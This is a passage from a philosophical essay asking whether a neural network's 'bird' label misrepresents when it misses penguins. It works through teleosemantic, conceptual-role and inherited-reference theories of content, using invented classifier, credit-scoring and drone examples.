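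Most of these theories explain functions by past selection. The philosopher Karen Neander holds, roughly, that a body part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that caused natural selection to favour the genes for that type. Networks have no genes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that some philosophers also count conditioning and selection among neurons as sources of content, and that it is hard to say what makes something a selection process. Training at least resembles such a process. A single network doesn't compete with rivals, but at each step many small changes to its weights are possible, and the program makes those that should reduce the error score.

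In Dretske's later theory, a state represents what selection or learning recruited it to indicate. This creates a difficulty if indicating allows no exceptions. Learning can recruit a state for indicating birds only if it does indicate birds, and a state that indicates birds without exception can't misrepresent anything as a bird. Error can therefore start only after recruitment has finished. But a network typically makes mistakes throughout training. If false alarms continued throughout training, the label never indicated birds in the strict sense, so training had no bird indicator to recruit.

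Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require reliability. She starts with the *consumers* of a representation, meaning the systems that use it. When a beaver splashes its tail to warn of danger, the consumers are the other beavers, which dive for cover. When a frog snaps at something small, dark and moving, one consumer of its visual state is its digestive system. On her account, a state means whatever had to be present in the world on the past occasions when the consumer did its job by using that state. Frogs were fed only when the state occurred together with frog food, so the state means frog food, even if most of the things that set it off were inedible. Such a state can misrepresent while selection is still going on. The bird label can therefore denote birds despite its 17 false alarms and 27 misses.

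Neander objects that Millikan's theory separates content too sharply from what an animal can detect. Paul Pietroski illustrated the worry with imaginary creatures called kimu. One kimu is born with a brain state that responds to red light, and he enjoys the sensation. His descendants climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The trait spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way" rather than "red", even though a kimu would follow a snorf painted red. Millikan accepts this result. She argues that we have to distinguish what causes a representation from what it represents. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, because nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

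The typical look of a bird corresponds to red here, and being a bird corresponds to being free of snorf. The label responds to the look, but its responses reduced the error score because the photographs showed birds. Millikan's approach therefore supports the full reading, at least if nothing other than birds would have reduced the score as well. Neander argues that the processing that leads to a perceptual state limits what that state can represent, and that vision has to represent visible features before anything hidden. This fits the claim that an early layer represents outlines, but it doesn't rule out that a later state represents birds, if the network reaches that state through outlines, textures and other visible signs.

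One of Fodor's doubts applies to both theories. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that respond to dogs, and these rabbits survive more often because they freeze when a dog is near. The doubt is whether selection favoured a response to dogs or to anything that looks like a dog. Millikan and Neander answered that only real dogs eat rabbits, so the response to dogs explains why the rabbits survived. This answer depends on dogs and lookalikes having different consequences. For a network in training, the only consequences are changes in the error score, which depend on which photographs are in the training set and how they are marked.

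Most of these theories fit the formula that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect. This explains why the label is about birds but birds are not about the label. Statistical measures such as mutual information can't explain this because they are symmetrical, so the label carries as much information about birds as birds do about the label. According to the formula, the difference arises because training altered the weights to fit the photographs and left the photographs unchanged. The formula also brings back the problem of the teacher. If we have to look into the minds of the people who did the optimising to find out what they were optimising for, we have explained the label's meaning by what those people meant. Natural selection shows that optimisation doesn't always need a mind, but people did supply the bird network's marks.

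### Credit scores

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss an invented credit-scoring program, SmartCredit, whose training raises this problem in a way that matters to the people it scores. Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage, and SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, which is too low for the loan. She asks what the number means. When the bank replies that it represents how creditworthy she is, she asks what makes it mean that.

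The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't help her because nothing in it is obviously related to credit. The bank then explains that the programmers trained the network on a database of millions of old cases, each with a person's history and the score that a human assessor had given. They ran the histories through the network repeatedly, and the program adjusted the weights to bring the network's scores closer to the assessors'. The bank adds that the same program could have learned to judge people's political affiliation or their favourite films from different training data.

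The structure of the network alone doesn't make 550 a credit score. Cappelen and Dever draw on *externalism*, the view that facts outside a system help to determine the content of its states. They argue that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and that philosophers must remove the human features before applying them to AI systems. For the predicate "high risk", they adapt Kripke's account of how words refer, starting from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs express this content because of their causal history. They treat predication, the act of applying "high risk" to someone like Lucie, separately, and suggest an account of it based on teleological function.

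Because the causal history includes the human assessors, we can understand Lucie's score in two ways. It might represent how likely she is to repay a loan, or it might represent the score an assessor would have given her. Suppose the assessors regularly gave low scores to people who moved house often, even though these people repaid their loans as reliably as anyone else. If Lucie has moved six times, her 550 could be a wrong estimate of her creditworthiness but still correctly predict an assessor's score. The program adjusted the weights only to bring its scores closer to the assessors', so its history gives some support to the second interpretation, although the bank uses the score as if the first were true.

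Research on real networks rarely raises questions of this kind. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that machine-learning researchers use "representation" for any internal encoding that helps a model do its task. They accept this usage in engineering but object when researchers draw philosophical conclusions from it. Their main example is the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that large models with different designs and training data come to resemble one another internally because they are all approaching the structure of a single reality.

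To test the hypothesis, researchers give two models the same inputs, measure how similar each model's internal activity is for every pair of inputs, and check whether the two sets of similarities match. Huh and colleagues found that the match improves as models become larger and more capable. Landau and Keren reply that this doesn't show what any state represents. For example, the similarities in two bird networks could match perfectly, with both placing penguins close to seals and far from robins, and we would still not know whether either network was wrong about penguins. They also cite a follow-up by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. After they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some more local forms of agreement remained.

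Landau and Keren conclude that to support a claim about what a model represents, researchers also have to identify the states that carry the content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and show what they cause inside the model. This list seems sensible, but it leaves the penguin question open until someone says what counts as success. For the bird network, the training set is the obvious place to look for an answer.

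### Three training sets

Suppose we have 10,000 photographs, of which 1,800 show typical birds, 200 show penguins and 8,000 show things that are clearly not birds. We can make three training sets from them. In the first, the annotators mark the penguins "bird". In the second, the engineers remove the penguins, leaving 9,800 photographs. In the third, the annotators mistakenly mark the penguins "not bird". The table shows how often a perfect detector of each category would agree with the marks.

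| Training set | Perfect detector of birds | Perfect detector of typical birds |
|---|---|---|
| Penguins marked "bird" | 100% | 98% |
| No penguins | 100% | 100% |
| Penguins marked "not bird" | 98% | 100% |

The first set gives the strongest support to the full reading. A network trained on it can still end up with a label that misses most penguins, because missing all 200 would lower its accuracy by only 2 percentage points. But each miss during training raised the error score and pushed the weights towards responding to penguins. The misses therefore count as failures on the training record alone, whatever the engineers intended.

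One may object that selection can only favour what something actually does. Hearts couldn't have been selected for pumping blood if no heart had ever pumped any. A defective pineal gland has ancestors that worked, but the bird network has no ancestor that was good at recognising penguins. If the network's label never responded to a penguin, it is hard to see how the label could have the function of detecting them.

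A defender of the full reading can answer that the label's function is to detect birds, which it did many hundreds of times in training. Responding to a robin reduced the error score because the photograph was marked "bird", and it made no further difference that robins are typical birds. The label in our worked example also responds to two in twenty atypical birds, so training had some correct responses to them to strengthen. This answer seems good enough for the first set, though it would be more convincing if the label had responded to more of the penguins.

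With the second set, "bird" and "typical bird" tie, as they did on the statistical measures when the sample contained no atypical birds. "Wolf" and "snow" would tie in the same way if every wolf in a training set stood in snow. Adding a million more robins would not break the tie, so this problem is different from a shortage of data.

We could choose between the two readings by asking why the annotators marked the robins "bird". They did so because robins are birds, and they would have marked a penguin the same way. This favours the full reading, but it again depends on the annotators' understanding of the word. We could instead ask which features the label responds to, as Dretske did with rust and air, and this favours the typical look. The photographs and their marks alone don't favour either answer. So when such a network misses a penguin, its training gives us no reason to say that the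 label has misrepresented the penguin.

Suppose the engineers add penguin examples marked "bird" and retrain the network. The retraining is a reason to count the label as a bird detector from then on, but it can't show that the label already had this function when the training data had no penguins.

The third set reverses the first. The program raised the error score whenever the label responded to a penguin, and adjusted the weights to make that response less likely. If function depends on what training rewarded, the label performs its function when it doesn't respond to a penguin. The engineers wanted a bird detector, so they would be right to say that something has gone wrong. But the mistake is in the annotators' marks, and the label responds exactly as those marks trained it to. Cappelen and Dever's SmartCredit would be in the same position if its human assessors had been unfair to some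 group of applicants.

Even the third set doesn't single out "typical bird", the narrow reading, because "bird other than a penguin" fits all of its marks equally well. The two categories differ on ostriches, but none of the photographs show one.

Wrong marks don't always change a label's function. Suppose the annotators had marked all the penguins correctly but carelessly given the wrong mark to 200 other photographs at random. A perfect bird detector would agree with 98 per cent of the marks, as it does with the third set, but here no other natural category would agree with more. A network could match the remaining marks only by memorising the individual photographs, which wouldn't help it with new ones. It is reasonable to say that a network trained on these marks learned to detect birds from slightly faulty examples. In the third set, the wrong marks follow a pattern that a network can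 learn.

So far we have compared only "bird" and "typical bird", but a label might also have the function of matching the annotators' marks. A detector of whatever carries the mark "bird" would score 100 per cent on all three sets, since the program compares the answers with the marks. This is the problem of depth again, at the other end of the network. The bird leads the annotator to form a judgement, the judgement leads to a mark, and the mark affects the error score. Of the bird, the judgement and the mark, the mark is the closest to the change in the weights.

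On this third interpretation, however, the label can't be right or wrong after training, because the new photographs carry no marks. We could say that it represents the mark an annotator would give. But an annotator who glanced at a distant bat might well mark it "bird", and the label would then be correct to fire for that bat. Someone who wants to predict annotators' answers could accept this, but it is a poor account of a label that people use to find birds. It also explains the marks badly, because the annotators were trying to say what was in the photographs, not what other annotators would say.

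An appeal to training therefore gives different answers in different cases. If the training set included penguins and they were marked correctly, a missed penguin is an error. If they were marked incorrectly, it is not an error, or is only the annotators' error. If the training set had no penguins, the answer depends on whether we count the annotators' understanding as part of the training. An engineer who knows only that the network "was trained on birds" doesn't know which case applies.

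### A network without a past

If content depends on history, two physically identical things can differ in what their states represent. In a 1987 thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" walks and talks like the original, but he has never learned anything and has no ancestors. According to classical teleosemantic theories, his inner states therefore have no functions, so he isn't thinking about anything.

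Most people find this hard to accept of Swampman. The corresponding case for networks is less fanciful. Suppose a computer fills a network with random weights, and by an enormous coincidence they exactly match those of a bird network trained on our first set. Both networks respond identically to every photograph, and neither applies its label to a particular penguin. This is an error only in the trained network, because nothing has given the random network's label the function of detecting birds or anything else.

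When engineers copy a file of weights to a thousand cameras, each copy has those weights because training produced them in the original, and usually because the original worked well enough to be worth copying. Biologists say similar things about genes. This history distinguishes an ordinary copy of a trained network from Swampman, who came into existence by chance. There is no reason to think that copying removes a label's function.

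The random network could also acquire a history of selection. Suppose the engineers had generated a huge number of random networks, tested each on marked photographs, and kept the one with the best score. No program adjusted its weights, but the engineers selected it over the others because its label responded to birds. The network has the function of detecting birds if the test photographs included penguins marked "bird", and we face the same tie as before if they included none.

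Nicholas Shea's theory is meant to handle such cases. As Landau and Keren explain it, Shea concedes that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. But as Swampman acts, gets feedback and settles into behavior that works, the inner states that guide this behavior acquire content. Functions can therefore come from learning or design as well as from evolution, as long as the states play a reliable part in the system's success. So Landau and Keren don't think the lack of an evolutionary history rules out content in language models.

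Shea's answer fits a network that continues to learn. If the random network's weights never change, feedback can't alter anything inside it, but its label might still get a function from the people who use it. Suppose a group of birdwatchers installs the network in a garden, finds that it reliably counts the robins, and keeps it for that reason. Its success then explains why it is still running, which may be enough. But the birdwatchers have never shown it a penguin, and nothing in their garden distinguishes "bird" from "typical bird", so this function wouldn't settle which of the two the label means.

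Differences in history can matter even when neither network came about by chance. Training on the two sets could in principle produce networks with exactly the same weights, like the original and its random duplicate, especially if training stopped before the penguins had much effect. If marks and photographs alone determine function, the first network would still make a mistake each time it ignored a penguin, while the second would make no definite mistake.

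Someone may take this as a refutation of teleosemantics, because the difference in content makes no difference to what the two networks will ever do. A teleosemanticist can reply that functions in general work this way. Two identical lumps of metal could be a paperweight and a broken machine part, and only the second would be failing at anything. The comparison is fair, but it means that a label's function can't be determined from the weights alone. An auditor without a network's training records can measure its recall for penguins precisely and still can't tell, on this theory, whether its misses are errors.

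## How the rest of the system uses a label

An auditor who can't find a network's training records can still examine what happens after its label fires. In the bird classifier, the internal state only raises the "bird" score, which appears on a screen. In a larger system, the label might change a route, trigger a warning or lead to the conclusion that the animal lays eggs. Many philosophers think such effects help determine what a state represents. If they are right, a label could denote all birds even though it rarely fires for penguins, because the rest of the system uses it as a label for birds.

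### The role of a symbol in reasoning

Conceptual role semantics is the main theory of this kind. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) describes it as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in an agent's perception, thought and decisions. This role includes what the representation would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does.

The theory works well for logical words. A symbol that joins two sentences means "and" if the thinker infers the joined sentence from the two parts together, and infers each part from the joined sentence. The theory also suits scientific terms such as "force", "mass" and "momentum". Nobody can define one of these without using others from the same group, so students learn them together by solving problems with them.

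The bird label's role would consist largely of the conclusions the system draws when the label fires. If the system concludes that the thing has feathers and lays eggs, but does not conclude that it can fly, then the label works in reasoning as "bird" does. This is some evidence for the full reading, however few penguins trigger the label.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth is a difficulty for conceptual role semantics. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. The inhabitants reason with the word "water" exactly as we do, but their word refers to XYZ. Some defenders of conceptual role semantics respond with a two-factor version, like Block's 1986 theory, in which a causal theory or something similar explains reference. Gilbert Harman instead keeps a single factor and includes the word's connections with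 the liquid itself in the role of "water".

On the two-factor version, the second factor determines whether the label's extension includes penguins, so the causal theories and their problems return. The two factors may also fail to match. Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked why a sentence couldn't have the role of "Water is greenish" but be true only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that conceptual role semantics doesn't restrict which roles go with which truth conditions, and that its opponents face the same question. The bird label could be a more realistic mismatch, with the role of "bird" but, by several of the causal measures, the extension of "typical bird". The two-factor theory allows this combination, so the label's role alone doesn't make a missed penguin an error.

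On Harman's version, the role includes the label's responses to things in the world, and therefore its misses, so we have to say which parts of the role are mistakes. Block illustrates the problem with an example from Kripke. One person means addition by "+" and mistakenly answers 5 for 57 + 65. Another means a function that matches addition everywhere else but gives 5 for those two numbers. Both give the same answer, but only the first person is wrong. Similarly, two networks might both fail to apply a label to a penguin, which is a mistake if the label means "bird" but correct if it means "typical bird".

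It is also unclear how much of a label's role counts towards its meaning. If every inference counts, a system that learns that birds carry a new virus has changed the meaning of its bird label, though most people would say it has only learned something about birds. Defenders of the theory have proposed counting only some inferences, such as those valid because of meaning alone or those that explain the symbol's other uses, but they don't agree on which. For the bird label, the disputed inference might be "it looks like a typical bird". The narrow reading is right if this inference is part of the label's meaning, but the full reading may be right if it is only an opinion about birds.

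### Information and use

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of principle in theories of content. *Information principles*, which underlie the causal and teleosemantic theories, explain what a state represents by what comes before it, such as the things it correlates with. *Use principles* explain it by what comes after, so that a state represents X, roughly, if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. Researchers who study networks rely on both, since they look for the inputs that activate a unit and also change the unit's activity to see what happens to the output.

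Few philosophers now expect either principle to be enough. Information seems to work well for perception, but it is hard to say what correlates with addition or democracy. Use does better with abstract concepts but often leaves their content indeterminate. Chalmers therefore favours combining the two, with information central to perception and use central to thought.

The worked example showed that information alone doesn't settle whether the label means "bird" or "typical bird". To see what use leaves open, suppose that the bird label controls a survey drone. When the label fires, the drone takes a longer route to keep its distance. It avoids robins, but it flies low over penguins. One use principle, which Chalmers describes as a classic, holds that a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. We can apply this to the drone in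 two ways:

- The label means "bird", and the drone's goal is to leave birds undisturbed. It disturbs the penguins because it fails to register that they are birds.
- The label means "typical bird", and the goal is to leave typical birds undisturbed. The drone has made no mistake about the penguins, which are irrelevant to its goal.

The drone's movements fit both descriptions equally well. The principle connects the content of the label with the content of the goal, so we can narrow one if we also narrow the other. To decide between the two descriptions, we need evidence about the goal that doesn't come from the label.

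Combining information and use helps determine what a label means only if the two agree or we know which takes priority. Chalmers's division gives information more weight for perceptual states, such as a bird detector in a drone's camera. But the detector's state also guides a plan, and use matters more there. The same label could therefore mean "typical bird" if we go by information and "bird" if we go by use.

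### An agent that has met only white rabbits

Different combinations of meaning and belief can also produce the same behavior. Suppose an agent has met many rabbits, all of them white, and uses the symbol R for them. R might mean "white rabbit", or it might mean "rabbit" while the agent also believes that all rabbits are white. Either way, the agent would behave the same in every situation it has met so far. It would apply R to the same animals, and if it learned that there was an R behind a hedge, it would expect something white.

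New situations might separate the two interpretations.

| What happens | If R means "white rabbit" | If R means "rabbit" and the agent believes that all rabbits are white |
|---|---|---|
| A brown rabbit appears | The agent doesn't apply R | The agent applies R and gives up the belief, or relies on the belief and doesn't apply R |
| A trusted speaker calls the brown animal an R | The agent disagrees, or starts to use R in a new sense | The agent gives up the belief and treats any earlier refusal to apply R as a mistake |
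| A trusted speaker says that some Rs are brown | The statement is a contradiction | The statement is surprising but could be true |

If the agent applies R to the brown rabbit, R probably didn't mean "white rabbit". But if the agent doesn't apply R, we learn little, because someone who firmly believes that all rabbits are white has a reason to conclude that a brown animal isn't a rabbit, even if it has long ears. The same problem arises when a system doesn't apply its bird label to a penguin. The label may mean "typical bird", or it may mean "bird" in a system that wrongly represents all birds as looking alike.

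An agent's response to correction gives further evidence of what its label meant, as with the child who applied "bird" only to flying things. Suppose an agent recorded "no R in this field" after seeing only a brown rabbit there, and later learns that brown rabbits are Rs. If R already meant "rabbit", the record was false and the agent should withdraw it. If R meant "white rabbit" and the agent has agreed to use it more widely, the record was true when made. Similarly, if a system learned that penguins are birds and then withdrew its reports of beaches without birds, it would be treating its earlier failures to report penguins as errors. If it started reporting penguins but left the old reports in place, it might have changed what its label meant.

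Even this isn't conclusive, because librarians who adopt a new catalogue may reclassify all their old books without thinking that the old entries were wrong. Block lists whether anything distinguishes correcting an old practice from changing to a new one as an unanswered question for conceptual role semantics. We would also have to ask whether the agent now thinks its past decisions rested on false reports, such as a decision to let a dog loose in the field because there was "no R" there. The more of its past decisions it reassesses in this way, the harder it is to describe the change as a new convention.

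We can test the belief directly through a general statement or through the agent's confidence. If R means "white rabbit", the agent should be certain from the start that the next R will be white. If R means "rabbit", its confidence should normally grow with experience. If an agent starts with no opinion about what proportion of rabbits are white and then meets n rabbits, all white, a standard rule of probability gives the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being white, which is 0.75 after two rabbits and 0.99 after ninety-eight. Growing confidence would therefore favour "rabbit", and we could observe it without finding a brown rabbit. Immediate certainty would not show that R means "white rabbit", since the agent might have assumed that animals of one kind are all the same colour.

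These tests require an agent that can hold the belief separately from the symbol. Chalmers distinguishes having concepts active from having an attitude to a proposition. A system with the concepts "kill" and "humans" both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Likewise, a classifier with states for "rabbit" and "white" doesn't thereby believe that all rabbits are white. If it can't combine the states, accept a general statement or revise its records, it has no response to most of the tests in the table, so there may be no fact about which interpretation is correct.

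Some indeterminacy about meaning would remain even for an agent that talked a lot. W. V. Quine pointed out that wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so it is hard to show from behaviour which of the two a speaker means. This doesn't affect whether a miss counts as an error. A photograph of a penguin shows both a bird and undetached bird parts, so failing to apply the label would be wrong whichever it means.

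### How the detector ought to work

Correction suggests a more general standard. On this view, a detector's meaning is what it ought to respond to, as far as the agent can tell, rather than what it responds to now. An agent that uses the bird label to protect birds has a reason to extend the label to penguins once it discovers that its detector has been missing them. Penguins then belong to the label's content, and missing them was an error by the agent's own standards. This view depends on how the label affects the agent's actions, so it is a version of the use principle.

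On this view, the label can be wrong about any particular thing, which a list of the label's causes would not allow. The view also explains why we hesitate over the fixed classifier, which has no purposes of its own and no way to detect that its label could be better.

However, an agent may want to change a detector for reasons unrelated to what its label means. Suppose the drone uses its label to avoid midair collisions. The drone would benefit from a detector that ignored penguins and responded to bats, so by this standard the label means something like "flying animal". This may be the right result if avoiding collisions is all the label is for. But an agent may also decide that it needs a different word, without changing what the old one means. A gardener who discovers that slugs do more damage than snails should start looking for slugs, but her word "snail" hasn't meant "slug" all along.

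An agent may also have good reasons not to correct a miss. If recognising penguins would take a second camera and double the cost, the best detector for the agent's purposes might still miss them. Setting the standard by what the detector should do if improvements were free would be an idealisation with the same problem as Fodor's ideal conditions.

The phrase "as far as the agent can tell" raises another problem. An agent that has never heard of penguins has no reason yet to change anything. If the miss is still an error, that must be because the agent would accept the change if it learned about penguins. But what it would accept may depend on who tells it and in what order. Block reports that some philosophers hope to solve Kripke's problem by appealing to people's dispositions to correct their answers, and to correct those corrections. Others reply that two people who mean different things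 by "+" might share all these dispositions.

The standard also depends on a goal that already has content. The missed penguin counts as a fault for the bird-protecting agent only because the agent's goal concerns birds, and we can ask why that goal concerns birds rather than typical birds. The goal's content may have a clearer source than the label's, such as an instruction from a person or a connection with many other states, so this objection isn't fatal for our purposes. But the view then explains the label's content by the goal's content, so it can't be a complete theory of content.

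### Three systems that miss a penguin

A fixed image classifier, a system with a planner, and a multimodal model can all miss the same penguin, but the rest of each system provides a different amount of evidence that the miss is an error.

In the fixed classifier, the label affects only the output score. No later process draws a conclusion from it or checks it against anything else. People use the score, and Harman's approach might count that use as part of the label's role. If a warden uses the classifier to find birds, a missed penguin is a failure for that purpose. But, as with the vending machine, the label would then mean something else if the classifier's next owner used it only to count songbirds.

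The drone's planner uses the label, and what this shows about the label's content depends on how the planner measures success. Suppose the drone meets the 200 birds and 800 other things of the worked example, and flies close to anything that doesn't set off the label. If the planner loses a point whenever the drone comes close to something that does set off the label, it loses none for the 27 missed birds, because the label determines what counts as a failure. If instead wardens record every disturbed bird and the planner loses a point for each one, it loses 27 points for the misses, 18 of them for penguins and ostriches. This second measure of success doesn't depend on the label, and it penalizes a missed penguin as much as a missed robin. This supports the first description of the drone, on which its goal concerns birds. The wardens' records concern birds because the wardens know what a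 bird is, so people still supply part of the content.

It may also matter whether success or failure ever changes the label. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. They argue that the robot's body does nothing to connect the language model's states with apples, because SayCan's designers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded. They contrast SayCan with an agent that learned the names of unfamiliar objects in a virtual world. That agent received rewards for picking up the right object when told, for example, to "pick up a dax", so its successes shaped the states it used.

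On their view, attaching a finished bird classifier to a drone would not by itself change what its label represents. On a pure use theory it would, because the label acquires new effects as soon as engineers connect the classifier. Neither answer is obviously right. It would be odd if plugging in a cable could turn thousands of cases where the classifier correctly withheld the label into errors, but also odd to ignore what the label does in the only system that uses it. If the drone keeps learning from the wardens' records and those records change the label, the two theories agree.

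The third system is a model that handles both pictures and text. It answers that there are no birds in a photograph of a penguin on a rock, even though it answers yes when asked in text whether penguins are birds. Unlike the other two systems, it has information that conflicts with its failure to detect the bird.

### One label or two?

Whether this conflict makes the miss an error depends on how the model's processing of pictures is connected to its use of words. A single state might become active both for pictures of birds and for text about them. On this account, the penguin belongs to the label's extension because of how the model uses the state in reasoning, and the picture failed to activate it. Or there might be two states, a visual one that responds to typical birds and a verbal one that leads to conclusions about all birds. The verbal state's content would then give us no reason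 to count the visual state's lack of response to the penguin as a mistake.

Asking the model what animal is on the rock would help locate the failure. If it answers "a penguin", it recognised the animal but didn't apply its information about penguins. If it then adds that there is a bird in the picture after all, it has corrected its first answer without our help. If it answers "a seal", it failed earlier, in identifying the animal, and the sentence "penguins are birds" couldn't have prevented that.

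Common training methods don't settle how many labels a system has. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, has one part that turns pictures into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that training brings the numbers for a picture and its own caption closer together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Pictures and words so come to share one space. But a photograph of a penguin may end up near "a penguin on a rock" and far from "a bird", and the training doesn't require the model to use one state for both.

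The number of labels may also be a matter of degree. Suppose the visual state is separate, but the system treats it as evidence for the verbal one, and the verbal one can overrule it. When someone writes "that's a penguin", the system infers that the picture contains a bird, rechecks the picture and changes its count. The visual state then functions much as a prototype does for a person, as a fallible sign of something that the rest of the system can represent in other ways. It seems reasonable to call the visual state's failure to activate a miss, whether or not we count that state as a second label. If the two states never affect each other, they are better described as two labels that happen to have the same English name.

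In their 2026 blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which has the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems may need a theory on which different components acquire content through different histories and functions. They are discussing language models combined with memory, tools and planning modules, but the idea also applies here: the visual state could denote typical birds while the verbal state denotes birds. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a network's states may have contents that match no human concept. If this is true of the visual state, neither "bird" nor "typical bird" would translate it accurately.

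The system must use the relevant information, not just contain it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, warn that a separate program trained to read a network's activity might extract information that the network itself doesn't use. Such a program might tell penguins from seals by reading the early layers of our multimodal model. If nothing else in the model used this difference, the program's success would be a poor reason to say that the model had recognised a bird.

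### Words inherited from human speakers

When the third system produces "penguins are birds", the word "birds" might refer to birds simply because the system learned the word from people who use it that way. Its sentence "there are no birds in this picture" would then be false, whatever its internal states represent.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend this possibility for models trained only on text. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants might happen to trace it in the sand, or a student called Luke might text it after reading a single line about Peano. Luke's message is about Peano even though it is false (Gödel proved the result), whereas the ants' pattern isn't about anyone. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong, so neither experience nor knowledge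 can explain the difference. They argue that Luke's message is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him.

They use this to answer the familiar objection that language models receive only strings of symbols and nobody can derive reference from the form of a symbol. They reply that the strings also have histories, since people wrote "Peano" to refer to Peano. Luke has no access to this fact, and the model doesn't need it either. Whether the model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses the name. They think its ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved it.

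A sceptic may say that members must at least draw the usual inferences, for example from "elm" to "tree". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a language model can learn exactly this kind of connection between words. Our multimodal model has learned the one from "penguin" to "bird".

Intentions are a harder problem. Speakers need not intend a word to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, since Luke's beliefs fit Gödel but his word refers to someone else. A more modest requirement is that speakers intend a word to refer to whatever its history in their community determines. They need not think about this explicitly, since young children don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models can have even this implicit intention, but warn against demanding more of them than of children.

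They close with the example of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. He learns to use it so well that they expect most people would say he refers to Peano when he writes the name. The example shows that a speaker can refer to things without perceiving them. It is less convincing as an analogy for a language model, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out. We may be willing to say that his words refer because we assume he has intentions.

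*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that history helps to determine reference but argues that this doesn't make intentions unnecessary. A speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature or about how words come to refer. So Luke can be ignorant of these things and still have the intention that a model may lack. This seems right, and it narrows the dispute, since Mandelkern and Linzen themselves allow that a modest intention might be required.

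*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also warns against making membership of a linguistic community too easy. It notes that Putnam expected speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers do, and that experiments could test whether models defer to people in this way. It also gives an example that raises a problem for using correction as a standard. A language model tends to give accurate information about birds when prompted to answer as a bird scientist, but may claim that birds are really robots when prompted to answer as a conspiracy theorist. If the same model accepts that penguins are birds under one prompt and rejects it under another, we can't easily tell which response shows how the word ought to work by the model's own standards.

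Other philosophers agree that at least some models can refer but give different conditions for it. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a word's history can secure reference for chatbots but not for language models as such. They also cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who think that language models don't belong to our speech communities. Lederman and Mahowald think the models' words refer anyway, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible.

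Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that text gives a model an indirect connection with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, and can think about it because others have told them about it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière also require the model to have a function whose success depends on how things are. Predicting the next word is not enough, because a prediction is correct if it matches the text, even when the text is false. They find this function in later training, in which people rank a model's answers for qualities that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

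This training has the same weakness as the human assessors' scores in the credit example, because people reward the answers they believe to be true. If they all thought penguins were mammals, training would favour the answer "no" to "Are penguins birds?" Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that the problem requires a direct connection between representations and the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

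Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the words a model produces and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether patterns of activity inside a model represent the world, and argue that they do by the standards of several leading theories. One could accept that a model's words inherit reference and deny that its internal states do, or the reverse.

If the model's words inherit their reference from English, its answer "there are no birds in this picture" would be false for the penguin on the rock, because "birds" in English covers penguins. That wouldn't show that the visual state behind the answer had misrepresented anything, since that state didn't come from a human speaker. If the state has the extension "typical bird", it was correctly inactive, and the mistake arose when the model translated it into English.

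## What tests on trained networks show

The bird label's record is invented, so we know exactly which birds it misses. With a real network, researchers have to find the state that corresponds to a category, collect the category members it misses, and work out why it misses them. They may find that neither the narrow nor the full reading fits.

### Typical birds or typical surroundings

Suppose a label fires for a photograph of a robin on a branch but not for one of a penguin on ice. The photographs differ in both the bird and the setting, and either could explain the miss. Engineers can find out which matters by swapping the settings. The invented figures below show how often the labels of two networks might fire.

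| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Robin on a branch | 95% | 95% |
| Penguin on ice | 10% | 10% |
| Robin on ice | 93% | 12% |
| Penguin on a branch | 12% | 93% |
| Branch with no bird | 3% | 90% |

The two networks perform the same on the ordinary photographs in the first two rows. Network A detects typical birds wherever they are. Network B detects branches, so its label isn't a narrower version of "bird". Network B resembles the classifier Freiesleben describes, which used snow to tell wolves from huskies. A low response rate for penguins therefore supports the narrow reading only if the label depends on the birds and not their surroundings.

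An unusual view can also cause a miss. If the label doesn't fire for a robin photographed from directly below, it detects birds only in their usual poses. Robins are typical birds, so this miss is an error on both readings.

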